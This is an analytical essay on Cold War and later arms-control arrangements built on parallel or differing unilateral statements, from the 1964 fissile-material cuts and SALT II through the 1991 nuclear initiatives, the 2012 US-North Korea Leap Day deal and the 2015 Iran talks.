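By early 1964 the United States was making more uranium and plutonium for bombs than its military needed. President Johnson ordered a 25 percent cut in enriched uranium production and closed four plutonium reactors. He then wanted to cut further and get Moscow to do something similar. American officials first considered inspection. According to the Office of the Historian's *Notes of Meeting*, Johnson asked in January about international checks on the reactors that were closing. A February draft of his message to Khrushchev, described in the Office of the Historian's *Arms Control and Disarmament*, proposed "appropriate inspection of some of the closed facilities." The two leaders' announcements on April 20 did not include inspection.

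Each leader made his own announcement that day, and Britain's prime minister, Alec Douglas-Home, followed on April 21.

| | What he announced | What he called it |
|---|---|---|
| Johnson | Total cuts of 20 percent in plutonium and 40 percent in enriched uranium, the new uranium cut to take four years | Not "a new international agreement or contract of any sort" |
| Khrushchev | An end to construction of two large plutonium reactors; a substantial cut in uranium-235 for weapons over several years, with no figure | In private, an "agreement" |
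| Douglas-Home | Military plutonium production already ending gradually | An "agreement," in Parliament |

The declassified letters show that the difference was deliberate. Johnson had asked Khrushchev in advance whether he could mention Soviet "parallel actions" in his speech. Khrushchev agreed in *Oral Message From Chairman Khrushchev to President Johnson* that each leader could refer to the other's message, much as Zhou Enlai would agree in 1972 to let the Americans explain a communiqué in their own way. Khrushchev also wrote that Moscow would "naturally" decide the size of its own cut after working out how much NATO was producing. He called the result useful but limited and "not a disarmament measure."

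Johnson described it very differently in public. At his news conference on April 23, he said that the United States had decided on its own initiative and explained its plan to the others, who had then announced "parallel decisions" on their own responsibility (Johnson, 1964, *The President's News Conference*). He called this "restraint by mutual example." He had a legal reason to avoid the word "agreement," since a 1961 law barred the government from binding the country to reduce its arms except by treaty or act of Congress. He also faced an election in November. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, on the day of his speech the White House published a letter on the military safeguards that the Joint Chiefs of Staff had requested alongside the test ban. The letter was presumably meant to reassure people who thought he was giving too much away.

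Khrushchev also faced criticism from China's government, by then his open rival in the communist world, which said that Washington had deceived him. He could defend a cut against that charge more easily if he gave no number for it.

In the House of Commons, the Liberal leader, Jo Grimond, asked whether anyone would police the arrangement. Douglas-Home answered that nobody had thought inspection necessary because "it suits both the Russians and Americans." Since everyone gained, he said, "nobody will be tempted to break it" (Hansard, 1964).

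He was right about the Americans, who stopped making highly enriched uranium for weapons altogether in 1964 and never resumed. The Soviet record is much less clear. The Soviet Union may well have kept its promise about reactors. Nuclear Engineering International's *Decommissioning plutonium reactors* dates the last two plutonium reactors at Seversk, in Siberia, to 1964 and 1965, so one of them was still under construction when Khrushchev made the promise. Podvig lists no new plutonium reactors after 1965, which fits a decision to cancel later ones, but his list can't show which reactors were cancelled, if any.

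There is more reason for doubt about uranium. Podvig found that the Soviet Union began installing gas centrifuges, a far more efficient way to enrich uranium, in 1964, the year of the announcement, and kept producing highly enriched uranium until 1988. A rough calculation from his figures suggests that the Soviet Union did more than half of its enrichment for weapons after 1964. Soviet plants had produced about 400 million separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment, by the end of 1987. Centrifuges supplied about 70 percent of these, or 280 million. Reactor fuel, exports and the navy used about 136 million units, which left 264 million for weapon-grade uranium. Even if all 136 million came from centrifuges, about 144 million of the units left for weapons were also produced by centrifuges.

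That doesn't prove Khrushchev broke his word. He had promised a reduction over "several years" from a level he never disclosed, and his colleagues removed him from office that October. Production could have dipped in the late 1960s and then risen, or grown more slowly than planned. Either would have let Moscow say it had kept the promise.

American intelligence would have struggled to find out at the time whether Moscow had kept up production. A 1960 US report, which Burr (2010) describes in *We can't go on the way we are*, warned that centrifuge plants would be "easier to conceal" than the older kind. Burr also explains that Moscow would have wanted to keep producing because its stockpile was smaller than America's, which is why it rejected a verified end to production throughout the 1960s. Nobody ever announced the end of the 1964 arrangement, which had no expiry date and gave neither side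 a way to show that the other had abandoned it.

### The SALT II limits, 1979 to 1986

President Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II, the second treaty from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, in June 1979. It capped each side's long-range missile launchers and bombers. After Soviet troops entered Afghanistan that December, Carter asked the Senate to put off its vote, and the Senate never held one. Both governments said they would keep to the treaty as long as the other did.

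Unlike the other cases, this one already had a long, detailed joint text. The two sides had negotiated definitions and counting rules for years and had a permanent body, the Standing Consultative Commission, where they could raise complaints. They had also promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide what the satellites were monitoring. Because the treaty's legal force was in doubt, each government declared that it would abide by it.

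Ronald Reagan had campaigned against SALT II, but as president he announced in 1982 that the United States would "not undercut" it if the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. He kept to the treaty's limits for four years while continuing to denounce them. In 1985, when a new Trident submarine was about to push the United States past one of the caps, he ordered the navy to dismantle an older Poseidon submarine, the *Sam Rayburn*. Reagan (1986), in *Statement on Soviet and United States Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, explained that he had done this "not to comply with or abide by a flawed and unratified treaty," but to give Moscow one more chance. The treaty would have required the same dismantling, but this framing let him observe it despite despising it.

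After the *Sam Rayburn* decision, a statement carried by the official Soviet news agency, Tass, accused Washington of "crawling" out of SALT II, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Say U.S. Tries to Wreck Arms Accords*.

Each side could count the other's silos and submarines well enough by satellite, and neither seriously accused the other of hiding many launchers. They argued about how to classify what they saw. SALT II allowed each side one new type of land-based intercontinental missile, and the Soviet Union had already used its allowance when the SS-25 appeared. Moscow said the missile was a modernized version of the older SS-13, while Washington called it a forbidden second new type. The treaty also prohibited encrypting the radio signals that missiles send during test flights if doing so impeded verification. Soviet engineers encrypted these signals, and the two governments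 disagreed about whether this impeded verification.

The third big American complaint was about a radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, which Washington said broke a separate treaty on missile defenses. Moscow insisted for years that the radar was for tracking satellites, but in 1989 its foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that it was a violation.

In May 1986 Reagan announced that he would no longer base American forces on the SALT limits. His classified internal order, reproduced in the Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Directive 227*, gives the same reasons as his public statement in almost the same sentences. One phrase differs, with the order describing no let-up in the Soviet "strategic force improvement program" and the statement no let-up in the Soviet "buildup." Reagan, at least, seems to have told Americans roughly what he told his own officials.

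The United States was still within the limits when he spoke. It exceeded them on November 28, 1986, when the air force fitted cruise missiles to its 131st B-52 bomber without retiring anything to make up for it. Moscow protested and said it would stay within the limits for the time being.

The caps had constrained both sides fairly little. By Reagan's figures, the treaty allowed each side 820 land-based launchers for missiles with several warheads. When it was signed, the United States had 550 such launchers and planned no more, while the Soviet Union had about 600. The caps also applied to launchers, not warheads, so the number of warheads on Soviet ballistic missiles grew from about 7,000 to more than 9,000 while both governments observed the treaty. The number might have grown further without a treaty, though there is no way to check that.

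### Short-range warheads, 1991 and 1992

In August 1991 hardliners in Moscow tried and failed to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev, and the Soviet Union began to break up. It had thousands of tactical nuclear weapons, short-range arms for use on a battlefield or at sea, spread across republics that were about to become separate countries. President George H. W. Bush asked his advisers for proposals in early September, and on September 27 he announced what became known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives.

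*The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (Koch, 2018) describes the American approach as "unilateral-reciprocal," meaning that the United States would act on its own and challenge Moscow to do something comparable. Bush's letters reached allied governments only on the morning of his announcement, and Moscow had just as little warning. By Koch's account, hardly any of the American steps depended on a Soviet response, except the proposals for talks and for the formal agreement that became START II, a treaty on long-range weapons. Gorbachev answered on October 5, 1991. Bush added further steps on January 28, 1992, and Boris Yeltsin, by then president of an independent Russia, replied the next day.

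| Tactical weapons | United States | Soviet Union, then Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Artillery shells and short-range ground missiles | Destroy all warheads | Destroy all warheads |
| Nuclear land mines | None left | Destroy all |
| Weapons on ships and attack submarines | Bring ashore, destroy many | Bring ashore, destroy a third |
| Air-defense missiles | None left | Destroy half of the warheads |
| Bombs and missiles for tactical aircraft | Keep some in Europe | Destroy half |

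The first items on Bush's and Gorbachev's lists match closely, and the later ones less so. Gorbachev also announced a one-year halt to nuclear tests, which Bush would never have accepted in a joint text. Because the announcements were separate, they could go out within eight days of each other without the two sides resolving that disagreement.

The American stockpile halved between 1990 and 1994, which Koch describes as the biggest reduction in so short a time in the country's nuclear history. Bush announced in July 1992 that the United States had finished withdrawing the weapons he had listed. NTI, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear security, estimates that the initiatives took perhaps 17,000 tactical weapons out of service. Most were Soviet. The Russian analyst Alexei Arbatov put the Soviet arsenal at about 21,700 tactical warheads in 1991, of which Moscow had promised to eliminate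 about 13,700.

Arbatov had to estimate because neither Gorbachev nor Yeltsin published a total. Without one, outsiders cannot check whether Russia destroyed a third of its naval warheads, and the initiatives did not provide for inspections. Russian officials have reported from time to time that the work was done or nearly done, but American officials have doubted it, especially for ground-launched weapons. In 2004 the State Department complained publicly that Russia had not entirely kept its commitments. Because the initiatives were not a signed agreement, the Russian foreign ministry was able to reply that they had been gestures of goodwill and that Russia had no obligation to break.

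Doubts have since spread to Russia's naval promises. Norway's military intelligence service wrote in 2023 that ships of Russia's Northern Fleet were again going to sea with tactical nuclear weapons. American estimates of Russia's tactical arsenal usually range from 1,000 to 2,000 warheads. The United States may also go back on part of what it promised. In its defense legislation for 2024, Congress ordered the Pentagon to have a new nuclear cruise missile for submarines ready by 2034. Neither government has formally withdrawn its 1991 promises.

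### The case for doing it this way

The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives were quicker than START, the treaty cutting long-range weapons that Bush and Gorbachev had signed two months earlier. START took nine years to negotiate and did not enter into force until December 1994. By then the American stockpile had halved and Russia had moved its tactical weapons out of Ukraine and Belarus. If Bush had insisted on a treaty, he would have had to negotiate it with the Soviet Union, which dissolved within three months of his announcement.

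Parallel statements also let governments get around legislatures. SALT II was probably headed for defeat in the Senate, but its main limits held for seven years anyway. This is an advantage only to those who think the limits were good, and a senator who had opposed the treaty could reasonably object that the United States was observing it without his consent.

Parallel statements also let each leader explain the restraint to his own supporters. Johnson could tell reporters that there was no contract while Khrushchev wrote to him of an agreement, and neither could have put his own description into a shared text. Reagan could dismantle a submarine to comply with a treaty he denounced.

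### The case against

The lack of common definitions did harm in at least two of these cases. The experiments at Los Alamos were arguably tests, and the two superpowers never agreed on whether a French bomb released Moscow from its promise. SALT II had pages of definitions and still broke down partly over the meaning of "new type." Announcements without definitions give the parties far less text to use in resolving such disputes.

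The more familiar complaint is the lack of inspection. NTI considers it hard for outsiders to tell whether the two countries have complied with the initiatives, whether the reductions can be reversed, or whether the governments mean to keep them. Johnson's advisers knew that the Soviet cuts in uranium production in 1964 would be hard to check too. A history of the Atomic Energy Commission posted by the human rights group ICAAD calls verification of those cuts "difficult." However, a verified agreement was hardly possible in 1964 because Moscow wanted to catch up.

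Parallel promises are also easy to leave. Most arms treaties require several months' notice, but the Soviet Union gave only a day or two before it resumed nuclear testing in 1961. The secret preparation beforehand did more damage than the short notice, because a government that gets ready to test during a pause can gain months on one that takes the pause seriously. American officials drew that lesson, and in 1963 the Joint Chiefs demanded readiness to resume testing as one of their safeguards.

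Conservatives in the 1980s also objected that one-sided restraint rewards cheating. The Heritage Foundation's 1985 report *A Strategy for U.S. SALT II Compliance* argued that if Reagan kept observing every provision unconditionally, Moscow would have no incentive to comply. This is a fair objection to unconditional restraint, but Reagan's was conditional, and he ended it. The objection is harder to apply to 1991, when Bush made most of his cuts unconditional and Gorbachev matched them within days.

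### What the lasting cases had in common

The two sides observed SALT II for about seven years, and much of the 1991 package still stands after 35. In both cases, they mostly gave up weapons they could spare. The Poseidon submarines were old, and Reagan retired two more in 1986 because refueling them wasn't worth the money. American nuclear artillery in Germany had become nearly useless by 1991 because its shells would have landed on German or Polish soil. The Soviet leadership feared losing control of its scattered warheads more than having fewer of them.

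The moratorium required much more of both countries. Their weapons designers had new bombs waiting, and each month without testing set back their work. It lasted the shortest time of the three arrangements with a visible record, although a large test is about the easiest of the restricted activities to detect. Douglas-Home's remark in Parliament explains much of this, since an arrangement tends to last when it suits both sides. However, he wrongly assumed that the 1964 cuts suited the Soviet Union as well as they suited America.

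Being able to watch the other side had a different effect.

| Arrangement | Could each side observe it alone? | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Test moratorium | Yes, except for small underground blasts | Soviet announcement, August 1961 |
| Fissile material cuts | Barely | No known end |
| SALT II limits | Yes for launchers; disputes over missile types | American announcement, then the 131st bomber, 1986 |
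| Presidential Nuclear Initiatives | Partly | No formal end; growing doubts about Russia |

Where satellites, aircraft or seismographs could detect the restricted activity, the restraint ended on a known date and the other government knew almost at once. Where they could not, the restraint has no clear end date. The 1964 promise, for example, may have lapsed within a year or two without anyone in Washington being able to tell. Observation therefore let each side rely on the other's restraint while it lasted and stop relying on it when it ended, but it didn't make the restraint last longer.

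Some steps in the 1991 initiatives were easier to observe than others. The United States and the Soviet Union both took their heavy bombers off alert, and the aircraft parked without weapons were visible by satellite. The withdrawal of artillery warheads from Germany was visible to the German government and, in time, to everyone else. Nobody has raised serious doubts about either step. The accusations against Russia concern warheads in storage buildings and ships' magazines, where satellites can't see them.

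## When did differing accounts break or strain an agreement?

Governments that gave different accounts of one agreement ran into serious trouble at least three times: after the first US-Soviet limits on long-range missiles in 1972, after an American understanding with North Korea in 2012, and during the nuclear talks with Iran in 2015. The differing accounts are the part outsiders can see, but they often result from the governments never having agreed in the first place. In those cases, identical press releases would only have hidden the disagreement for longer.

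### SALT I and the "heavy" missile

President Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the SALT I Interim Agreement in Moscow on May 26, 1972, freezing the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years. Its second article barred both sides from converting launchers for "light" missiles into launchers for "heavy" ones. Washington feared that the Soviets would otherwise put missiles like the huge SS-9 in silos built for the smaller SS-11. But the article did not define "heavy," and Soviet negotiators rejected every numerical definition.

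The delegations dealt with such points in papers attached to the agreement, which NTI's *SALT I* reproduces. Sometimes one side read out a statement and the other confirmed it. When Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, stated that silos could not grow by more than 10 to 15 percent, his Soviet counterpart, Vladimir Semenov, replied that this matched Moscow's understanding. Smith got no such reply on heavy missiles. His delegation recorded its regret and declared that Washington would treat as heavy any missile "having a volume significantly greater than that of the largest light ICBM" then in service. The delegation assumed that Moscow would give this "due account."

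Semenov tried the same thing for the Soviet side. He announced that the Soviet Union could add submarines if America's NATO allies built more of theirs. Smith rejected this in writing, and rejected it again when Semenov repeated it on the last day.

Haste played some part. On May 19, Kissinger (1972) told Smith that Moscow was complaining about the slow pace, that Nixon wanted an agreement by May 24, and that the definition of a heavy missile was still unsettled. By May 23 the delegation had drafted its sentence of regret, according to the notes to a message from Smith (1972). An earlier telegram in the State Department's records already mentions a unilateral U.S. statement as a possible outcome.

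The Soviet Union began testing the SS-19, the successor to the SS-11, in April 1973. The new missile had about 50 percent more volume than the old one, according to a Pentagon paper returned with *SALT Compliance* (Connor, 1976). The Ford administration complained in January 1975. Moscow answered that the Interim Agreement limited launchers, not missiles, and that the two sides had settled the matter in 1972. The Pentagon conceded in the paper that the SS-19 broke neither the article on heavy missiles nor the limit on silos. President Ford noted that the paper "may answer responsible critics."

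#### Did the American statement cause the dispute?

Sidney Graybeal, who took part in the talks and later handled compliance disputes, thought the two sides had disagreed from the start. He testified to senators at a secret hearing in September 1979, and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee published most of it six weeks later as *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). He believed Washington had to make the statement alone because the Soviets knew exactly how big the SS-19 would be and would not agree to a definition that ruled it out. The silo limit would keep an SS-9 out of an SS-11 silo, he said, but nobody should have expected it to keep out an SS-19.

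The statement still did harm, mostly in Washington. Phyllis Schlafly, a conservative activist who campaigned against SALT, quoted Henry Kissinger's briefing of June 15, 1972, in which he promised a safeguard against any missile "larger than the heaviest light missiles that now exist." Schlafly was a biased source, but Graybeal remembered the same impression on Capitol Hill. When the Soviet SS-19 appeared, someone there told him that even if it was not a technical violation, it was surely "a violation of the agreement as presented to Congress."

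Senator Edmund Muskie told the hearing that politicians who favor a treaty are tempted to use unilateral statements "to pick up a vote or two on the Senate floor." The statement turned a point that American negotiators had lost into a charge that the Soviets had cheated, though it did not create the disagreement over the SS-19.

#### Whose conduct the statement was about

A separate statement can be useful when a government describes its own conduct. At the same hearing, Senator Jacob Javits pointed out that Washington meant to keep sharing nuclear information with its European allies under SALT II and would announce this before Moscow ratified. Both witnesses agreed that such a statement would help. If the Soviets complained later, Washington could reply that it had told them in advance. The Cold War restraints that lasted were also mainly announcements by each government about its own conduct.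 In the SS-19 statement, by contrast, Washington tried to limit what Moscow could build.

One side's statement can even help the other. In April 1972 the Americans stated what they would count as illegal testing of a radar for missile defense, and exempted radars used for range safety or for taking measurements during tests. Soviet crews then used the radar of the SA-5 air-defense system to track ballistic missiles in flight, and Moscow defended this as measurement. Graybeal said of the American statement, "That one may have hurt us."

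Silence from one side also caused trouble. In 1972 American negotiators gave Moscow a list of both countries' test ranges for missile defense, and the Soviets neither confirmed nor corrected it. Three years later a new Soviet radar appeared on the Kamchatka Peninsula, which was not on the list, and Moscow said a test range had existed there all along. In 1979 some administration officials were still telling senators that Soviet silence about American statements on SALT II amounted to consent, though Graybeal warned them that "silence does not mean agreement."

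### The Standing Consultative Commission

The ABM Treaty provided for a permanent US-Soviet body to consider compliance questions and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous." The two governments set it up in December 1972 as the Standing Consultative Commission. Each side had a commissioner, a deputy and a staff of experts, and the commission met in Geneva at least twice a year. Either commissioner could call an extra session or write to the other between sessions. By September 1979 the commission was in its sixteenth session.

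Under the commission's rules, the two commissioners could not publish their proceedings unless both agreed. Robert Buchheim, the American commissioner in 1979, believed this privacy was a large part of why the commission worked. In his view, Soviet officials would tolerate almost any language in a closed room, including the word "cheating," but they "do not take well to it out in the street."

By then, Washington had raised eight questions and Moscow six. The table gives the results of five of these questions, based mainly on the State Department's July 1979 report, which the committee printed with the hearing.

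| Complaint | Raised by | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| New Soviet silos that might hold missiles | Washington | More intelligence showed them to be launch-control bunkers; closed in 1977 |
| SA-5 radar tracking missiles | Washington | The tracking stopped within weeks; closed in April 1975 |
| 41 old Soviet launchers not dismantled on time | Washington, but Moscow admitted it first | Moscow set a new date and agreed to hold back new submarines until it had caught up |
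| Large shelters over American missile silos | Moscow | Washington cut their size by almost half in 1977 and stopped using them in 1979 |
| The SS-19 | Washington | Passed to the negotiators of SALT II |

In the first four cases, the two sides had a rule and disagreed about the facts or about whether one of them had kept it. The bunkers, for example, looked like missile silos, and the Pentagon feared that about 150 of them could eventually hold missiles. A public accusation in 1973 would have been false. The commission gave American analysts time to find that out and let Moscow explain the bunkers without appearing to confess.

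The SS-19 was a different problem because the commissioners had no agreed rule to apply. They discussed it for a few months, then deferred it in April 1975 because the SALT II delegations were already negotiating a definition. Graybeal supported the deferral, since a government that negotiates the same point in two places is "likely to buy the same horse twice."

A few months later, a paper for the National Security Council (1975) reported as a breakthrough that Moscow had agreed to define a heavy missile. The definitions appear in an article of the 1979 treaty (The American Presidency Project, *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*). The two sides made the SS-19 the upper limit for a light missile, which ended the dispute by giving Moscow what it had wanted in 1972.

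Even then, the Americans supplied the SS-19's figures in a unilateral statement, giving 90,000 kilograms at launch and 3,600 kilograms of payload. Senator John Glenn thought his government was making the same mistake again. The CIA's witness replied that Washington would use the figures for its own new missile and was not imposing them on Moscow. Still, American negotiators became warier of unilateral statements. When Soviet officials later offered to halve the total payload of their missiles and record this in such a statement, Paul Nitze, one of Reagan's arms control advisers, doubted that it would be enough, according to the White House record.

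### The Leap Day understanding, 2012

American and North Korean diplomats met in Beijing on February 23 and 24, 2012, two months after the death of the North Korean leader Kim Jong Il. On February 29 each government published its own account. North Korea would stop long-range missile launches, nuclear tests and uranium enrichment at its Yongbyon complex, and the United States would provide 240,000 metric tons of food. Outsiders named the arrangement after the date. The table sets the two texts side by side, from Veterans For Peace's *US Statement on US-DPRK Bilateral Discussions* (2012). (DPRK is North Korea's official abbreviation, and the IAEA is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.)

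| Subject | Washington | Pyongyang |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles | Moratorium on "long-range missile launches" | The same words |
| Yongbyon | Halt to "nuclear activities," including enrichment | Halt to enrichment only |
| Duration | Nothing | "While productive dialogues continue" |
| Inspectors | Monitor the enrichment halt and confirm that the reactor is disabled | Monitor the enrichment halt |
| Food | A "proposed package," with intensive monitoring and details still to settle | The US "promised to offer" it; no monitoring |
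| Why the North agreed | To show its commitment to denuclearization | Because Washington asked, and to keep a good atmosphere |
| Later talks | Nothing | Priority to lifting sanctions and supplying light-water reactors |
| 1953 armistice | Cornerstone of peace | Cornerstone of peace until there is a peace treaty |
| Satellite launches | Nothing | Nothing |

Several of these differences affect what North Korea had agreed to do. The American account required it to stop all nuclear activity at Yongbyon, including work on a new reactor, while its own account allowed construction to continue. Pyongyang had also given itself a way out of the whole arrangement by making it conditional on productive dialogue, which it could judge for itself. The Arms Control Association's *N. Korea Agrees to Nuclear Halt* quotes this condition.

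A satellite launch, rather than any of those differences, ended the deal. On March 16 North Korea announced that it would put a satellite into orbit to mark the hundredth birthday of its founder, Kim Il Sung. Satellite rockets use much the same technology as long-range missiles. Washington called the plan a breach and suspended the food aid before the launch. The rocket took off on April 13 and broke up within a couple of minutes. The UN Security Council condemned the launch, and on April 17 Pyongyang declared that it was no longer bound by the February understanding. The inspectors never returned to Yongbyon, and the United States never shipped the 240,000 tons of food. North Korea put a satellite into orbit that December and tested a nuclear weapon the following February.

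The two accounts of the Leap Day deal matched on satellites. Both governments wrote "long-range missile launches" but interpreted the phrase differently. The problem came from leaving the phrase undefined, and the separate texts around it made the problem worse.

#### Did the separate statements matter?

There is good evidence that the disagreement predated the agreement. North Korea had called its 1998 and 2009 rocket launches satellite launches and claimed a sovereign right to them. After the March announcement, American officials said their negotiators had told the North Koreans during the talks that the United States would regard a satellite launch as a breach. If so, the negotiators in Beijing knew of the disagreement, and Pyongyang went ahead with the launch anyway. A rocket of that size takes more than two weeks to prepare, so North Korea had almost certainly planned the launch before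 it agreed to the moratorium.

One argument against the separate statements of 2012 is that they let the negotiators announce a deal without finding out whether they agreed on satellite launches. Wording that plainly covered satellites already existed. In 2009 the Security Council, with Washington's vote, had demanded that North Korea not conduct "any launch using ballistic missile technology." If the diplomats in Beijing had needed a single text, the Americans could have insisted on those words, and the North Koreans would have had to accept or refuse them. A refusal in February would have left Washington without a deal to announce.

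Washington could at least have put the warning in its own statement. Like the statement on heavy missiles, which did not bind Moscow, this would not have bound Pyongyang, but it would have told Congress and America's allies what the United States thought it had been promised. The administration instead had to explain in March that it had given the warning orally. Critics had already raised the possibility that North Korea would renege. The blog One Free Korea reprinted the State Department's background briefing under the title *It's still Day One. Have they reneged yet?* (2012).

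The food aid made the collapse worse. American officials had long maintained that they did not use food as a bargaining chip, yet their statement presented the aid alongside the moratorium, and Pyongyang's presented it as one of a set of simultaneous moves. *U.S.-DPRK Food/Nuclear Announcement* (2012), a briefing by the Washington research center CSIS, noted that the United States had agreed only to meet and settle the details. When Washington suspended the shipment, it confirmed North Korea's account that the food was part of the exchange.

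### Iran and the "right to enrich," 2013

The nuclear talks with Iran produced two disputes over wording, and the first did little damage. On November 24, 2013, Iran and six powers (the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China) agreed on an interim deal in Geneva. Iran would stop enriching uranium above 5 percent and freeze most of its program in return for limited sanctions relief. Within hours, President Hassan Rouhani told Iranians that the world had recognized their right to enrich uranium. John Kerry, the American secretary of state, said on television that no such right existed and that the deal did not recognize one.

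Each man could find support in the common text. It referred to Iran's right to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which does not mention enrichment. It also described a final settlement that would include a "mutually defined" enrichment program. Mohammad Javad Zarif, Iran's foreign minister, had made such a text possible a week earlier by saying that Iran's right was inalienable and so did not need anyone's recognition.

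The dispute over whether Iran was enriching uranium by right or by concession did not change what happened at its enrichment plants, because the text specified what Iran had to do, including the level of enrichment, and IAEA inspectors checked compliance. Iran kept to the main limits until the final deal replaced them.

### The Lausanne fact sheets, 2015

The second dispute was more dangerous because the joint statement was only about a page long and left out most of the numbers. Zarif and Federica Mogherini, the European Union's foreign policy chief, read it out in Lausanne on April 2, 2015, after eight days and nights of talks, as Al-Monitor (2015) reported. The same day, the White House released a four-page fact sheet that supplied the missing numbers. The Iranian news agency Fars published a rival fact sheet, in Persian only, and attributed it to Iran's foreign ministry, according to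 MEMRI's *Debate In Iran Over Publication Of Iranian 'Fact Sheet' On Lausanne Talks* (2015).

The main dispute was over how quickly sanctions would end. Under the American account, relief would come in phases as inspectors verified Iran's steps, while Iranian negotiators insisted that all nuclear-related sanctions would end at once. In tweets that Israel National News collected, Zarif wrote that there was "no need to spin using 'fact sheets' so early on." He quoted the joint statement, under which Washington would "cease the application" of its sanctions, and asked whether that was gradual. He left out the rest of the sentence, which tied the relief to the IAEA's verification that Iran had carried out its main commitments.

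Zarif gave up most of the point within two days, accepting on April 4 that a deal would be signed and carried out on different days, with a gap between them that the negotiators had not yet discussed, according to EA WorldView (2015). But on April 9 Rouhani and Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, said there would be no final agreement unless sanctions ended at once. Asked about the discrepancy, a State Department spokesman said of the American paper, "It wasn't a negotiated fact sheet," according to Middle East Eye's *Iran sanctions to remain in place until after final deal*.

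#### Spin or unfinished business?

Most of the evidence suggests that the accounts differed because the negotiations were unfinished. Zarif admitted that nobody had negotiated the gap. The Iran Primer's *Key Issues in Dispute on Nuke Deal* shows that the two sides also differed on advanced centrifuges and inspections. They had given themselves three more months to settle such issues. According to a comparison by Harvard's Belfer Center, Zarif's deputy, Abbas Araqchi, called the American use of "suspension" a mistake but added that only the text of the final agreement mattered, which suggests he expected the difference to disappear.

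Still, publication made the remaining work harder. The White House needed a detailed account because Congress was about to vote on a bill giving itself the power to review any deal, and a vague page from Lausanne would not have held off the skeptics. Iranian hard-liners then used the American details to attack Zarif and demanded that Iran publish its own. Iran's atomic energy agency drafted a fact sheet, but the foreign ministry held it back. A second full list in English would have publicly committed the two governments to incompatible numbers, so withholding it probably helped the talks more than any clarification could have.

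The Christian Science Monitor's *US, Iran at odds over sanctions relief* asked whether it had been a mistake to go public at all. Khamenei repeated his demand in June, but the negotiators finished three weeks later, and he accepted a deal that did not meet it. This suggests that the public positions did less harm than people had feared that April.

#### The text of July 2015

On July 14 the seven countries and the EU announced the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, which ran to about 160 pages with its annexes. It settled each of the April disputes by replacing the contested word with dates, quantities and procedures.

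| Dispute | American fact sheet | Iranian account | July text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Relief in phases, after verification | All end at once, on signing | Main relief on a single "Implementation Day," once the IAEA had verified Iran's steps |
| Advanced centrifuges | Limited research for ten years | Research continues | Named models, with a schedule for each |
| Wider inspections | Iran will accept the IAEA's Additional Protocol | Voluntary and temporary | Provisional application, with ratification to be sought within eight years |

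Washington did best on sanctions, since relief did not come until January 16, 2016, six months after the announcement, though Iran could point out that most of it then came on one day. The negotiators also kept wording that each side could read its own way, in which the EU would "terminate" its sanctions and Washington would "cease the application" of its own. The American sanctions laws remained, but the president waived them, so he could tell Congress that he had suspended sanctions and Rouhani could tell Iranians that the sanctions were gone. The ambiguity was harmless as long as the waivers continued, because everyone knew which banks could do business on which day.

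The text mentions no "right to enrich." It sets out how much uranium Iran could enrich, to what level and at which plant.

### A standing body or a better text

The commission in Geneva could not have settled the SS-19 dispute by itself, because a missing rule has to go back to negotiators with authority to make concessions. The unexplained silos raised a question of fact, and a good definition of "heavy" would not have told Washington what was in them. Parties with that kind of doubt need a private place to ask about it. The AI texts of September 2026 leave "incident" undefined, so they are missing a rule, as in the SS-19 dispute.

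The Iran deal had both remedies. It created a Joint Commission of the parties, which met at least every three months and worked largely in confidence. In 2016 the IAEA twice found Iran slightly above 130 metric tons of heavy water, a material used in some reactors. Iran could argue that 130 tons was an estimate of its needs rather than a strict limit. It shipped the surplus to Oman, and the dispute did not escalate. The Leap Day deal had no comparable body, and between March 16 and April 13 the two sides argued through press statements.

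A single agreed text helps only if it settles the disputed points. In September 2005, North Korea, the United States and four other countries issued a joint statement on the North's nuclear program, in which they agreed to discuss supplying it with a light-water reactor "at an appropriate time." The next day Pyongyang announced that it had to receive the reactor before it disarmed, while Washington said disarmament had to come first. The Security Council resolution that endorsed the Iran nuclear deal in 2015 was also ambiguous. It "called upon" Iran to avoid activity on missiles designed to carry nuclear weapons. When Iran launched a space rocket in 2017, Western governments objected, and Tehran answered that the rocket was not designed to carry such weapons. The seven countries that negotiated the Iran deal had two years to do so, but they left open a version of the question that ended the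 Leap Day deal.

Graybeal argued against writing everything down, because a precise limit encourages the other side to design around it and a general one leaves more room to object. He was glad that SALT II did not specify which missile test signals the Soviets could encrypt. That worked out badly, because the Soviets kept encrypting over Washington's objections. His argument fits better where the objecting side can act on its complaint.

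Careful wording also cannot keep a government in an agreement it no longer wants. President Trump understood the terms of the Iran nuclear deal and left it in May 2018 because he thought they were bad. He objected that its limits expired and did not cover missiles.

The commission's confidentiality rule also caused problems for the US government at home. When articles about Soviet "violations" appeared before the special session of early 1975, the government could not answer them in detail without breaking the rule. In February 1978, after Melvin Laird, a former defense secretary, had accused Moscow of cheating in *Reader's Digest*, the State Department published a summary of the disputes. Moscow objected to the release the next month. According to *Trying to Soothe SALT's Critics*, a press report of the time, the summary found that the Soviets had exploited every loophole but committed no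 clear-cut violation. Muskie doubted that this would persuade anyone. He said people are more inclined to believe a specific charge that nobody answers specifically than a general assurance.

The commission could settle disputes only if both governments wanted them settled. In the 1970s each side changed its conduct at least once after a complaint. The commissioners were still meeting under the same rules in the late 1980s, but Reagan wrote in *National Security Decision Directive 260* (State Department copy) that another year of intensive exchanges there had failed to correct Soviet noncompliance.

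## What happened to the 2015 US-China understanding on cyber theft?

The disputes over the SS-19 and the Leap Day deal came from wording that the two sides had never settled. Barack Obama and Xi Jinping largely avoided that problem in September 2015. They promised that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets for commercial gain, and both governments published the promise in almost the same words. Three years later, an American intelligence official said that China was breaking it.

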